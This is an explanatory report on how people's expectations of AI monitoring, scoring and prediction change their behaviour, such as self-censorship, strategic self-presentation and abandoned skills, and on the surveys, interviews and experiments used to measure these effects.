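# Measuring harms that arise because people expect AI monitoring, scoring or competition

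## How expecting an AI system can cause harm before it acts

An AI system has direct effects on people when it acts, for example by rejecting an application, flagging a message or taking over someone's work. People also change their behaviour because of what they expect a system to do, sometimes when it has never affected them directly or does not even exist. An anticipatory effect is a change in behaviour or wellbeing caused by such an expectation. One form is the chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful speech, reading or association for fear of what might follow. Another is strategic self-presentation, in which people change what they show an assessor to match what they think it rewards. A third is pre-emptive deskilling, in which people don't acquire, practise or keep a skill because they expect AI to make it worthless.

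The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the conditions for a chilling effect in the spring of 2025. According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told EPA managers that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to search staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk. One manager reportedly passed on the advice "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Reuters could not confirm that any such AI was running. The EPA said it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with ...", but did not directly address whether it was using AI to watch its workers. PEER, which supports public employees in environmental agencies, has filed records requests for any keyword alert lists and any dashboards that score employees on measures such as "ideological neutrality".

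*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports a survey of 1,421 people who applied for jobs through Equalture, a company that sells game-based recruitment tests. The applicants had not been told who assessed them, and were asked to guess on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). The average guess was 4.69, and applicants who leaned further towards the algorithm reported more strategic self-presentation, meaning that they adjusted their behaviour more. The link is weak (a correlation of 0.12, so the guess accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in reported adjustment), and because both answers come from one survey, they can't establish which led to which. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, describes Equalture's software as not using AI, though it may still score the games by a fixed formula, which an applicant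 could fairly call an algorithm.

Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old student at Miami University in Ohio, switched her major from business analytics to marketing in spring 2026 because AI can now automate the basic statistics and coding she was learning (Gecker and Sanders, 2026, *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major to marketing*). She had not yet applied for a job, so no AI system had rejected her. In a survey covered by Poets & Quants' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* (2026), 16% of students had changed their major over worries about AI.

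### The causal chain

In each case, people form a belief about what a real or rumoured AI system does or will do. They then change their behaviour, and somebody loses something as a result.

A claim of anticipatory harm needs evidence that people expected an AI system, changed their behaviour because of it and lost something as a result. The loss is often the hardest to establish, and none of the three cases has yet established it. The EPA reporting documents a rumour and a warning, but nobody counted messages before and after, so it is only a plausible guess that staff communicated less. The Equalture applicants said that they adjusted their behaviour, which is some evidence of a change but not of a loss. Timperman certainly changed her plans, but she is keeping analytics as a minor and plans to study it further in a one-year master's programme, so she may end up better off.

 

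The person who changes their behaviour may not be the one who is harmed. *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026) describes a simulation by Goergen and colleagues in which more than a quarter of the people who cleared a strict cutoff for analytical traits under AI assessment would have missed it under a human assessor. Where places are limited, those people gain at the expense of the applicants they displace and perhaps the employer. In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026), Romero, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, reports hearing from civil society groups in nearly every region that they now assume somebody is watching them. Some move money from their core work into digital security, and some have deleted websites and archives to protect staff. The people these groups exist to help bear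 part of the loss.

Anticipatory effects come from people's beliefs about a system, so a system that does not exist can have them and a secret one may have none. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book on chilling effects, recounts how Clearview AI secretly marketed facial recognition to police forces before the *New York Times* exposed it. People who had never heard of the company had no reason to avoid a protest because of it, but the police could still use it to identify them. The absence of a chilling effect therefore does not show that a system is harmless. Disclosing a system can also change how people behave. Goergen and colleagues point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act make more people aware of AI assessment, and that this awareness triggers the change in behaviour.

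Surveillance studies usually trace the idea that expecting to be watched can control behavior to a prison design. Bentham's *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a series of letters written in 1787, described a circular building with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Blinds and partitions kept prisoners from seeing whether anyone was in the lodge. Bentham granted that no prisoner could be watched at every instant. The next best thing was that each prisoner, unable to satisfy himself otherwise, "should conceive himself to be so". The French philosopher Michel Foucault, in "Panopticism" from *Discipline & Punish* (1975), read the design as a general model of power. He argued that such surveillance is "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action", and that the prisoner ends up enforcing the rules on himself. Foucault stressed that the power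 must be both visible and unverifiable, so that the prisoner always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone is looking. Neither Bentham, who proposed the building, nor Foucault, who interpreted it, measured how prisoners behaved.

### Before deployment, and under a working system

People may react to an AI system before it is deployed, or they may react to what a running system might do to them but has not done. These two kinds of anticipation call for different measurements.

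Foreign students applying for US visas in 2025 come close to the first sense. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told embassies to stop scheduling new student visa appointments while the government prepared wider vetting of social media. Context's *'Silenced and monitored'* describes a Nigerian student, Owolabi, deleting posts about US policy before officials had revealed the new procedures. A Barbadian student, Blackman, deleted his X and Facebook accounts. The example only partly fits, because most applicants had been required to disclose their social media names since 2019, and the policy had already affected Blackman directly when he acted, as an email had told him that his application was on hold. Neither student said that he feared an AI system in particular.

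Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, gives an everyday example of the second sense. He keeps his workplace messages dull and puts nothing personal into his institution's Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, though he has no evidence that anyone reads either. According to Microsoft's documentation, its compliance software records every Copilot interaction for auditing, but by Illingworth's account no employer has been shown to have disciplined anyone over what they typed into such a tool. Penney describes something similar in Chula Vista, California, where police drones have flown about 20,000 times since 2018 and some residents say they are afraid to use their own backyards.

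Before deployment, a researcher knows that the system's operation has not caused a change in behaviour, because the system has not run. However, people are reacting to a system they imagine, and their behaviour may change again once they meet the real one. Once the system is working, direct and anticipatory effects mix. A penalty directly affects the worker who receives it, and a colleague who sees it may start to hold back for fear of being penalised too. One person can also experience both effects. If someone who has already been penalised stays silent for fear of a second penalty, the silence is still anticipatory.

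### What a count of decisions leaves out

An impact assessment is a structured study of a system's likely or actual effects on people, made before or during its use. The system's record of decisions is the obvious place to start. It shows how many people the system rejected, how many messages it flagged, and how often it was wrong and for whom, but it leaves out people who never applied or never wrote a message.

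In a hiring experiment by Irlenbusch, an economist at the University of Cologne, and co-authors, the women least inclined to compete received the strongest evaluations of any subgroup under pure AI assessment, but they also applied least often. An auditor who looked only at scores would conclude that the AI treated these women very well, and would miss that many of them had not applied. The problem is worse with monitoring, because a system that frightens everyone into silence will have almost nothing to flag, so its record would look excellent.

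Romero wants human rights impact assessments to move "beyond a narrow cause-and-effect framework" and consider the cumulative harm of surveillance systems as a whole. She is right that a list of separate decisions is too narrow, but assessors who consider a wider range of harms still need to ask what would have happened without the surveillance. The groups she describes are also going through a funding crisis, so without that comparison an assessor can't tell how much of their decline surveillance caused.

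### Separating the system from the belief

Let Y(d,b) be the outcome, where d is 1 if the system runs and 0 if it does not, and b is 1 if people believe it runs and 0 if they do not. In an invented example, the system is an AI monitor and the outcome is the average number of posts per employee on a workplace forum each month.

| | People do not believe it runs (b = 0) | People believe it runs (b = 1) |
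|---|---|---|
| System does not run (d = 0) | Y(0,0) = 10 | Y(0,1) = 8 |
| System runs (d = 1) | Y(1,0) = 9.5 | Y(1,1) = 7 |

The top right cell is the false rumour, and the bottom left is the secret system. When the system runs and people believe it is running, the total effect is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 7 − 10 = −3 posts a month.

How much of the fall from 10 posts to 7 comes from belief depends on which cause is added first. If belief is added first, with no system running, posts fall from 10 to 8, so belief accounts for −2 and the system for the remaining −1. If the system is added first, posts fall from 10 to 9.5, then to 7 when people come to believe in it, so belief accounts for −2.5 and the system for −0.5. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two causes together remove half a post more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a real warning to one employee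 makes the others more afraid. An assessor could divide that half post evenly between the two causes and report −2.25 for belief and −0.75 for the system, but the even split is a convention that no extra data would confirm.

It is more useful to choose the comparison that fits the decision. If management wants to know how much a false rumour would reduce posting, the answer is 2 posts. If management switches the monitor off but nobody believes it has done so, posts rise only from 7 to 8, and two thirds of the loss remains.

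Each of these comparisons relies on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system or without the expectation of it. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, because the same employees cannot both believe and not believe in the monitor in the same month. Assessors instead compare later behaviour with an earlier measurement, called a baseline. A baseline is a good substitute for the counterfactual only if nothing else that matters has changed in the meantime.

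A before-and-after comparison can miss part of a monitor's effect if the baseline is measured after people have begun to expect the monitor. Suppose management announces the monitor in March, the assessor starts counting posts in April, and the monitor goes live in May. By April people already expect it, so the baseline is 8 rather than 10. After the launch the count is 7, and the assessor reports an effect of −1. That figure is right for the effect of switching on the monitor among people who already expected it, but the total effect is −3, because two posts were lost before the counting began. Economic studies have the same problem when firms or students react before a technology arrives.

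A rumoured system may have no announcement date, so the assessor has to look for records from before anyone was talking about it. In the visa case, that could mean going back to before the disclosure rule of 2019. A count of applicants' posts from April 2025 would predate Rubio's order, but it would already be missing whatever people had stopped saying since the 2019 rule.

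## Asking people what they avoid because they feel watched

Researchers can ask people whether they hold back because they feel watched. The right questions depend on why people hold back, which the two main theories of chilling effects explain differently.

### Deterrence and conformity

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out the deterrence theory in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Laws are vague, courts make mistakes, and a trial is expensive even for a defendant who wins. Someone who wants to say something lawful therefore can't be sure of escaping punishment, and may keep quiet. If Schauer is right, people hold back more when the penalty is heavier, when they think it is more likely, and when they are less sure what the law allows.

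Penney thinks that fear of legal punishment explains too little. He believes that people who feel watched work out what others expect of them and conform to it. He regards this tendency as "deeply ingrained in our psychology", according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026). *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, describes the result as speech and behaviour that fit more closely with established power. A person who conforms may post as often as before but become blander.

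Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022), in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, extend the idea to everyday life online. They define dataveillance as the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, storage and analysis of people's digital traces by states or companies. In their model, a news story or an online experience, such as an oddly well-targeted advert, reminds someone of this collection. The person feels more tracked and holds back from something lawful, such as looking up an illness or giving an opinion. If this happens often enough, it may become a habit.

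To measure deterrence, a researcher would ask how likely people think officials are to see a post, what they think would happen next, and whether they have dropped any topics. Those questions would miss someone who replaced an angry post with a mild one. To find conformity, the researcher has to ask what people think the watcher approves of and whether their own posts have moved towards it. This is harder to ask well, because people also tone things down to avoid annoying their friends, even without surveillance. The acts in the dataveillance model are so small that few people would remember them a month later, so in a randomised experiment Festic and colleagues repeatedly asked participants over six weeks how comfortable they felt doing such things.

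### Testimony from people under surveillance

Romero and two British-based academics, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, published *Pushed Into the Shadows* in April 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, they drew on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all targets of digital surveillance. Some described censoring themselves, avoiding gatherings and certain contacts, and giving up social media or the internet. Others carried on but moved to encrypted channels, softened their language or made themselves less visible.

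The testimony is good evidence that similar reactions occur under very different governments, but not of how common they are. It covers 152 people in 84 states, fewer than two per state on average, which is too few to compare countries. It also leaves out people who had not been targeted.

Murray, Fussey and colleagues had used a similar approach on a smaller scale in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), which reports 44 interviews, 12 in Zimbabwe and 32 in Uganda. They interviewed opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists who had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They asked for concrete episodes, such as the moment a person realised that someone was watching and what they did differently afterwards.

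In both countries, participants censored themselves. They avoided anyone they thought was under surveillance, and others avoided them for the same reason. They also lost trust in their colleagues, which made it hard to organise. A Zimbabwean activist had given up on big demonstrations and held small ones among trusted friends, because anybody else might be an informer. Another participant had turned down well-paid artistic work for fear of clashing with the authorities.

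It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The interviewees feared informers, phone taps and being followed, all of which carried the threat of prison, torture or forced disappearance. Murray and colleagues consider it untenable to isolate the effect of one technique. One Ugandan asks before posting whether the post is "worth being taken back [to prison] for", which is an anticipatory effect, but it stems from having already been imprisoned.

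The choice of interviewees also biases the results in opposite directions. Everyone in the sample had unusually good reason to be afraid, so the interviews overstate how much an ordinary citizen holds back. But they were all still doing some kind of political work, so the study missed anyone whom surveillance had frightened out of politics completely, which is among the strongest chilling effects.

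### Counting answers from union members and writers

The most detailed recent figures come from unions suing the US government over its AI-aided monitoring of visa holders' social media. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) describes a survey by the United Auto Workers, which has about 120,000 members in higher education. More than 1,000 members replied, and the union asked further questions only of the 770 who already knew about the monitoring. Of those, 471 (61%) said they had changed their social media activity as a result. Among the 257 noncitizens, 217 (84%) said so. The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance Powering Trump’s “Catch and Revoke” Deportation* reported that 61% had changed "their behavior", which is broader than what the members told the union.

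Of the 770 people, half (384) had held back at least one post, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted an account. Criticism of the Trump administration was the most common subject, followed by criticism of Israel or support for Palestinians.

Subtracting the noncitizens from the totals leaves 513 people, of whom 254, or about half, changed their activity. The gap between 84% of noncitizens and 50% of everyone else is the survey's most informative result. Both groups belong to the same union and answered the same questions, so if members were exaggerating to help their union, there is no obvious reason for noncitizens to exaggerate so much more. Schauer's theory predicts a gap in this direction, since the government can deport noncitizens. It is also consistent with citizens holding back, since many of those who did were afraid for somebody else. But the survey can't show how much of the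 change came from deterrence and how much from conformity, because the reason that respondents endorsed was worded as fear of "immigration-related scrutiny or targeting".

The writers' organisation PEN America ran surveys of the same kind after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. More than 520 American writers answered the first one that autumn. *Government Spying Causing American Writers to Self-Censor* reports that 16% of them said they avoided controversial topics because of surveillance, and another 11% had seriously considered doing so. *Global Chilling* (2015) describes the second survey, which covered 772 writers in 50 countries.

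PEN America concluded from the second survey that self-censorship in democracies was approaching the level in undemocratic countries. It based this on figures that combine writers who had censored themselves with writers who had only considered it. In countries that Freedom House rates as free, 34% had avoided a topic or seriously considered doing so, compared with 61% in countries it rates as not free. The shares who had actually avoided a topic were 20% and 41%. The figure for avoiding internet searches on controversial subjects was 26% in both groups, but self-censorship in speaking and writing was still much more common in the countries rated not free. Only 74 of the writers lived in those countries, so the comparison is rough.

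### Where the percentages go wrong

People who care about a survey's subject are more likely to answer it. About a thousand replies is under 1% of the UAW's membership in higher education alone. PEN America acknowledged that the writers it surveyed had chosen to take part, that nearly all of them had some link to PEN, and that the results could not be generalised to writers as a whole.

Results from a second union show that the rate depends heavily on who answers. Among members of the Communications Workers of America who knew about the monitoring, 41 of 126 (33%) had changed their social media activity, about half the UAW's rate of 61%. The difference is partly because only 9 of the 126 were noncitizens. If the UAW's respondents had included the same small share of noncitizens, its rate would have been about 52%, so most of the difference between the unions remains unexplained.

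The 61% also leaves out everyone who hadn't heard of the monitoring, and they can hardly have changed their posts because of it. Counting them as unchanged lowers the share to 471 out of more than 1,000, or at most 47%. For the Communications Workers, who had 223 respondents in all, it falls from 33% to 18%. Either figure is legitimate as long as the reader knows whether it covers everyone who replied or only those who knew about the programme.

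Members who already knew were probably more anxious to begin with, since people with something to lose follow the news about it. We therefore can't conclude that telling the rest of the membership would push 61% of them into silence too. Penney ran into the same problem in a survey he describes in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). Respondents who knew more about news stories on the National Security Agency were more likely to hold back because of government surveillance. The stories may have frightened them, or they may have read more of the stories because they were already afraid.

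Both the UAW and PEN America also used the phrase "as a result" to ask people to name the cause of their own behaviour, which people are often bad at. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

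UAW members could have changed their behavior for several reasons. In March 2025, federal agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a green card holder and former UAW member who had been active in pro-Palestinian protests at Columbia University, and senior officials publicly promised more arrests. That month, one member on a student visa cleared their accounts of anything about Palestine or gender identity, citing both the detention of Khalil and other students and the government's general policy. We can't know what that member would have done if the arrests had happened without the monitoring. The union's definition of the monitoring also didn't mention AI, so the 61% figure covers government surveillance in general and is hard to justify as an estimate of what AI adds.

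All these faults could make the figures too high, but fear of the survey itself could make them too low. PEN America warned that the writers most worried about online surveillance may have refused to fill in an online form about it, and several who did take part said they had hesitated. About a fifth of the 772 respondents didn't reveal which country they lived in. A foreign student who has just deleted her accounts also has reason to ignore an email asking what she deleted.

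Even an honest answer doesn't show what the person would otherwise have said. The 384 UAW members who held back at least one post might have held back one each or hundreds. One member estimated that their online engagement had dropped by about 75%, but that is a guess about posts they never made. Researchers sometimes ask a hypothetical question instead. In Penney's survey, 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they received a personal legal threat over something they had posted. Such questions don't rely on memory, but they only measure people's predictions about themselves, which may overstate or understate how much they would hold back.

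The word "changed" also doesn't show the direction of the change. Twenty-seven UAW members had made a private account public, 22 of them because they believed the government might act against them otherwise. All but one of the 27 had also taken steps to limit access to what they said on social media. Anyone who looked only at their privacy settings would have concluded they were becoming more open. Some members, mostly US citizens, said the policy had spurred them to do more for the union.

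Better survey design can fix some of this. Researchers can ask about recent posting before they mention surveillance, ask the same questions of people who have never heard of the programme, and survey respondents again some months later. For the repeat survey to show a change, the first round has to happen before the news breaks. PEN America first asked its questions in October 2013, four months after the Snowden story broke, so it had no baseline.

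### Hiding individual answers in a list

A list experiment lets people admit to something without anyone knowing that they have. The researcher splits respondents into two groups at random. In an invented example, the first group sees four statements about the past year:

- I bought something after seeing an advert for it.
- I joined a new social media platform.
- I muted a friend or relative.
- I posted a photo of a meal.

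The second group sees the same four statements plus a fifth: "I held back a post because the government might see it." Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them, so someone in the second group who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three.

Suppose the first group's average is 1.80 and the second group's is 2.15. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups should be alike in their shopping, muting and meal photos, apart from chance differences. The extra 0.35 comes from the fifth statement, so the researcher estimates that 35% of people held back a post.

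This works only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four. Someone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the fifth is true of them, so the researcher should choose four ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

The estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question, because every answer now includes four things that the researcher doesn't care about. If 770 respondents, the number in the UAW survey, are split evenly into two groups and the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/385 + 1/385), or about 0.072. An estimate of 35% would then have a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 49%. If the same 770 people had answered a direct question and 35% had said yes, the standard error would have been √(0.35 × 0.65/770),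 or about 0.017, and the interval would have been 32% to 38%.

To be as precise as the direct question, the list experiment would need about 13,500 people. For a group the size of the UAW's 257 noncitizens, its margin of error would be about 24 points either way, too wide to be of much use.

A list experiment may still be worthwhile where people have strong reasons to distort their answers. A frightened union member might deny having deleted anything, and an angry one might exaggerate to help the lawsuit. Hiding individual answers weakens both motives. But the method still misses people who never open the survey, and the fifth statement still requires respondents to know why they stayed silent.

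### What interviews pick up that counts miss

In 2007 the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued, in a passage that Murray and colleagues quote, that if courts accepted self-reports, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one. He also thought it impractical to demand empirical proof, since often nobody can produce it.

Murray and colleagues reply that many separate accounts with the same pattern are stronger evidence than a single person's assertion. They add that counts, such as those in studies of online searches after Snowden's disclosures, show that people looked up suspicious topics less often but lack the detail to show what happened as a result.

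Their first point is only partly convincing. The 44 interviewees were chosen for the same reason, answered similar questions and belong to activist circles that often discuss surveillance, so some agreement is expected. The accounts are stronger where they include something another person could check. A Ugandan government critic said that the owners of media houses had persuaded them to tone down their television appearances, and that they now "talk in parables". The owners could confirm or deny this, and recordings of the appearances presumably exist.

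The second point is much stronger. The critic who talks in parables still discusses politics on television, so a count of appearances or topics would show no change. A well-known Zimbabwean said that about a third of what they tweet comes from people in government, business and civil society who are afraid to share it themselves. A count of tweets would include those people's information but would not show that they have stopped speaking in their own names.

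Organisations also withdraw quietly. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes groups that drop critical vocabulary from their publications and donor reports, and relabel human rights work as neutral "aid". Romero (2026), in *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide*, adds that movements split up their projects so that trouble with one won't spread to the others, and then struggle to recruit anyone outside their circle. UAW members told their union that they had kept their names out of meeting minutes and turned down co-author credit on a union-related paper. EFF, whose lawyers represent the unions, mentions a member who decided not to report a wage theft claim.

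Interviews can help an assessor decide what to count, though they can't show how many people do any of these things. A researcher who hears about the Zimbabwean's tweets can add a survey question on whether people have asked someone else to post for them. After hearing about the relabelled aid work, a researcher can compare the wording of a group's annual reports over ten years, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer.

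## Experiments that tell people AI is watching or predicting them

An experiment can estimate what people would have said or done without the surveillance, which surveys and interviews can't show. The researcher randomly chooses whom to tell about an AI system, and either keeps the system the same for everyone or uses none.

The researcher holds d fixed in Y(d,b) and varies b by randomly choosing who hears the message. Because the choice is random, the people who hear nothing provide an estimate of what the others would have done without the message. If no system runs, the difference between the groups estimates Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), which in the invented workplace forum was the two posts lost to a false rumour. If the monitor runs for everybody but only half the employees hear about it, the difference estimates Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), or −2.5 posts in the forum. Leaving the system out is cleaner because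 no direct effects can get mixed in.

### Giving up a dollar because an AI has predicted you

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four experiments with 1,305 people. They adapted a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Each participant sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. The instructions explain that an AI has already predicted the choice. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted both. The participant's choice can't change the contents.

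| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted, so a person using what philosophers call causal reasoning takes both. A person using evidential reasoning treats their own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If they trust the AI completely, they expect $3 for taking only Box B and $1 for taking both, so they take only Box B and give up the extra dollar. Philosophers still argue about which kind of reasoning is right, and Naito and Shirado don't call giving up the dollar irrational.

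There was no real predictor, so d was 0 throughout. In the first study, the "AI" predicted "only Box B" for every participant. A comparison group played for the same payoffs, but with a random picker wheel deciding what went into Box B. Of the 100 people in the AI group, 41 took only Box B, against 26 of the 100 in the wheel group. In the second study, with 601 people, 45.0% took only Box B with an AI and 15.3% did with a random generator. Some participants first chatted with a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about their last expensive purchase and finished by implying that it knew what they would do next. The chat made no difference, as 42.0% of these participants took only Box B, so the word "AI" was apparently enough to produce the effect.

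Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so they rose more than the percentage of people who gave up the dollar. That percentage was about 43% in the AI groups and 18% in the random groups, or 2.4 times as high with AI. The odds ratio was about 2.0 in the first study and 4.3 in the second. Chance alone would not easily produce such a gap, so the pooled figure looks more certain than it is.

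The paper's claim that over 40% of participants treated AI as a "predictive authority" is too strong, because 18% gave up the dollar even when only a random device was involved. The AI message accounts for the other 25 percentage points.

The reported 10.7–42.9% loss of earnings needs the same correction. Both figures describe a loss of 43 cents per person, measured against what people would have earned if everyone had taken both boxes: $4 if the AI always predicts "only Box B", and $1 if it always predicts "both". Compared with the random groups, the message cost people about 25 cents each, or 7–30% of their earnings.

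It is less clear why people gave up the dollar. If p is the chance that the AI predicts correctly, an evidential reasoner expects 3p from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) from taking both, so leaving the dollar makes sense only when p is above two thirds. Participants in the AI groups put its accuracy at 62–63% on average, below that threshold. People who left the dollar also trusted the AI about as much as people who took it. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they linked their choice to the one they had expected to make, but they inferred this from a model rather than measuring it. Some participants seem to have misread the game. One expected the AI to predict the safe option and so "chose the other option", which pays nothing if the AI did predict the safe option.

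In a third study, 303 people said what they would do in invented everyday situations. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, and they chose whether to turn down another company's interview. Across three such scenarios, people gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert did, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. People therefore deferred to human predictions as well as AI ones. The comparison with no prediction is also weaker than in the box game, because those versions left out what the company was rewarding. Someone who reads that a firm favours candidates who don't look elsewhere may decline the interview out of ordinary caution.

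In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. When the AI always predicted "both boxes", the share taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the fifth. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% in the second study's random groups and conclude that the effect outlasted repeated wrong predictions. This is plausible, but the comparison group came from a separate study and had played only once. The predictions were also wrong only for participants who took Box B alone, and even they had seen at most four wrong predictions before their fifth choice.

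Meanwhile, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. I̶t̶

 may equally be ordinary learning, since anyone facing an AI that always predicts "both boxes" earns $1 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, an auditor who looked only at the accuracy record would think the AI was improving.

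### Playing differently to teach an AI

People may also change their behavior because they expect an AI to learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject splits they consider unfair.

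*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) describes the same team's earlier work with this method. In the first experiment, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. A random half were told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them in every round. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, but treated higher offers no differently. People behaved the same way in a second experiment when only strangers would face the AI, so they weren't just trying to get better offers for themselves.

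In the 2024 paper, participants who had trained an AI and chose to come back still played differently, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and her co-authors call this a habit. It could also be a wish to be consistent, because someone who turned down $2 on principle last time may feel silly accepting it now.

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool thinks participants may not have been considering the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out". The team's next paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), supports this view. Some of its participants were training an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or others, so teaching it to accept low offers would have paid best,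 but they still rejected unfair offers.

Outside experiments, people usually learn about AI training from a consent notice, which few read. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants chose whether to allow training and whether to read about it. Most agreed without reading, and they played like people who knew nothing about any training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Because they chose to read it, they may already have cared more about fairness, so the result doesn't show that making everyone read would change everyone's behaviour. The study does suggest that experiments with a reminder in every round overstate the effect of an ordinary privacy notice.

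### Warnings about government surveillance

The best-known experiment on surveillance notices, published by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff in 2016, predates the current concern about AI. Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants about government surveillance. She showed all 255 a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to give their opinion. She drew on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them.

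The reminder's effect depended on what people thought of surveillance. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, those who supported it, and to a lesser degree those who tolerated it, said they would speak up more when they believed they were in the majority and less when they believed they were in the minority. This looks more like the conformity Penney describes than fear of punishment. A simple count of comments could miss the effect, because extra comments from the majority could offset fewer from the minority. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about an invented post, and she divided a small sample by both their attitude to surveillance and whether they thought they were in the majority, so the result needed a larger test.

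Karpa (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Before answering a set of sensitive and harmless questions, participants were randomly assigned to read a reminder that the government conducts surveillance, an assurance of privacy, or neither. The reminder lowered the response rate on the sensitive questions by about three percentage points. Skipping a question is real behaviour, unlike a statement about what one would post, and the sample is large enough to detect a small change. Karpa measured silence in a survey, while Stoycheff measured willingness to disagree with other people, so the experiment is not a replication.

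Karpa's three-point effect is much smaller than the 61% of UAW members who said they had changed their social media activity, but the two figures measure different things. The union asked about everything members had done since learning of a programme, whereas Karpa measured what one more reminder added in a country where many people presumably already expected the government to be watching.

### Watched by software or by a person

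In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared how people respond to monitoring by AI and by humans. In one experiment, 157 students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park, monitored either by a research assistant or by an account named "AI Technology Feed" that the researchers had created. After three minutes, the assistant or the account told each group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes. Those monitored by the supposed AI came up with 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 for those monitored by the assistant. The monitoring was criticised by 31% of students in the supposed AI condition and 7% in the assistant condition.

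In the earlier experiment, the human assistant spoke to the students while the AI account sent text, and the assistant did not stay in the room throughout. Schlund and Zitek removed both differences in a repeat with 117 people. The gap narrowed, but participants monitored by the AI still produced fewer ideas, an average of 6.18 against 7.74. They also felt less autonomy, though this did not statistically explain the gap.

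Everyone in both experiments was monitored, so these results don't show that AI monitoring makes people less productive than no monitoring. The AI may have discouraged people, or the assistant may have spurred them on while the AI had no effect. The watcher also criticised everyone's work, so part of the gap may be a reaction to criticism from a machine, which is a direct effect. The researchers would have needed a silent AI account and a group with no watcher to isolate the effect of anticipation.

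Schlund and Zitek think that people feel constrained by an algorithm because they doubt that it understands context. van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, make a similar argument about online crowdworkers, based on a survey rather than an experiment. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) argued almost the opposite, that tracking feels less unpleasant when people believe no human is looking. The purpose of the tracking may explain the disagreement. When Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre, people felt less autonomy if an algorithm evaluated their performance than if a human did. The difference disappeared when the stated purpose was to help them improve.

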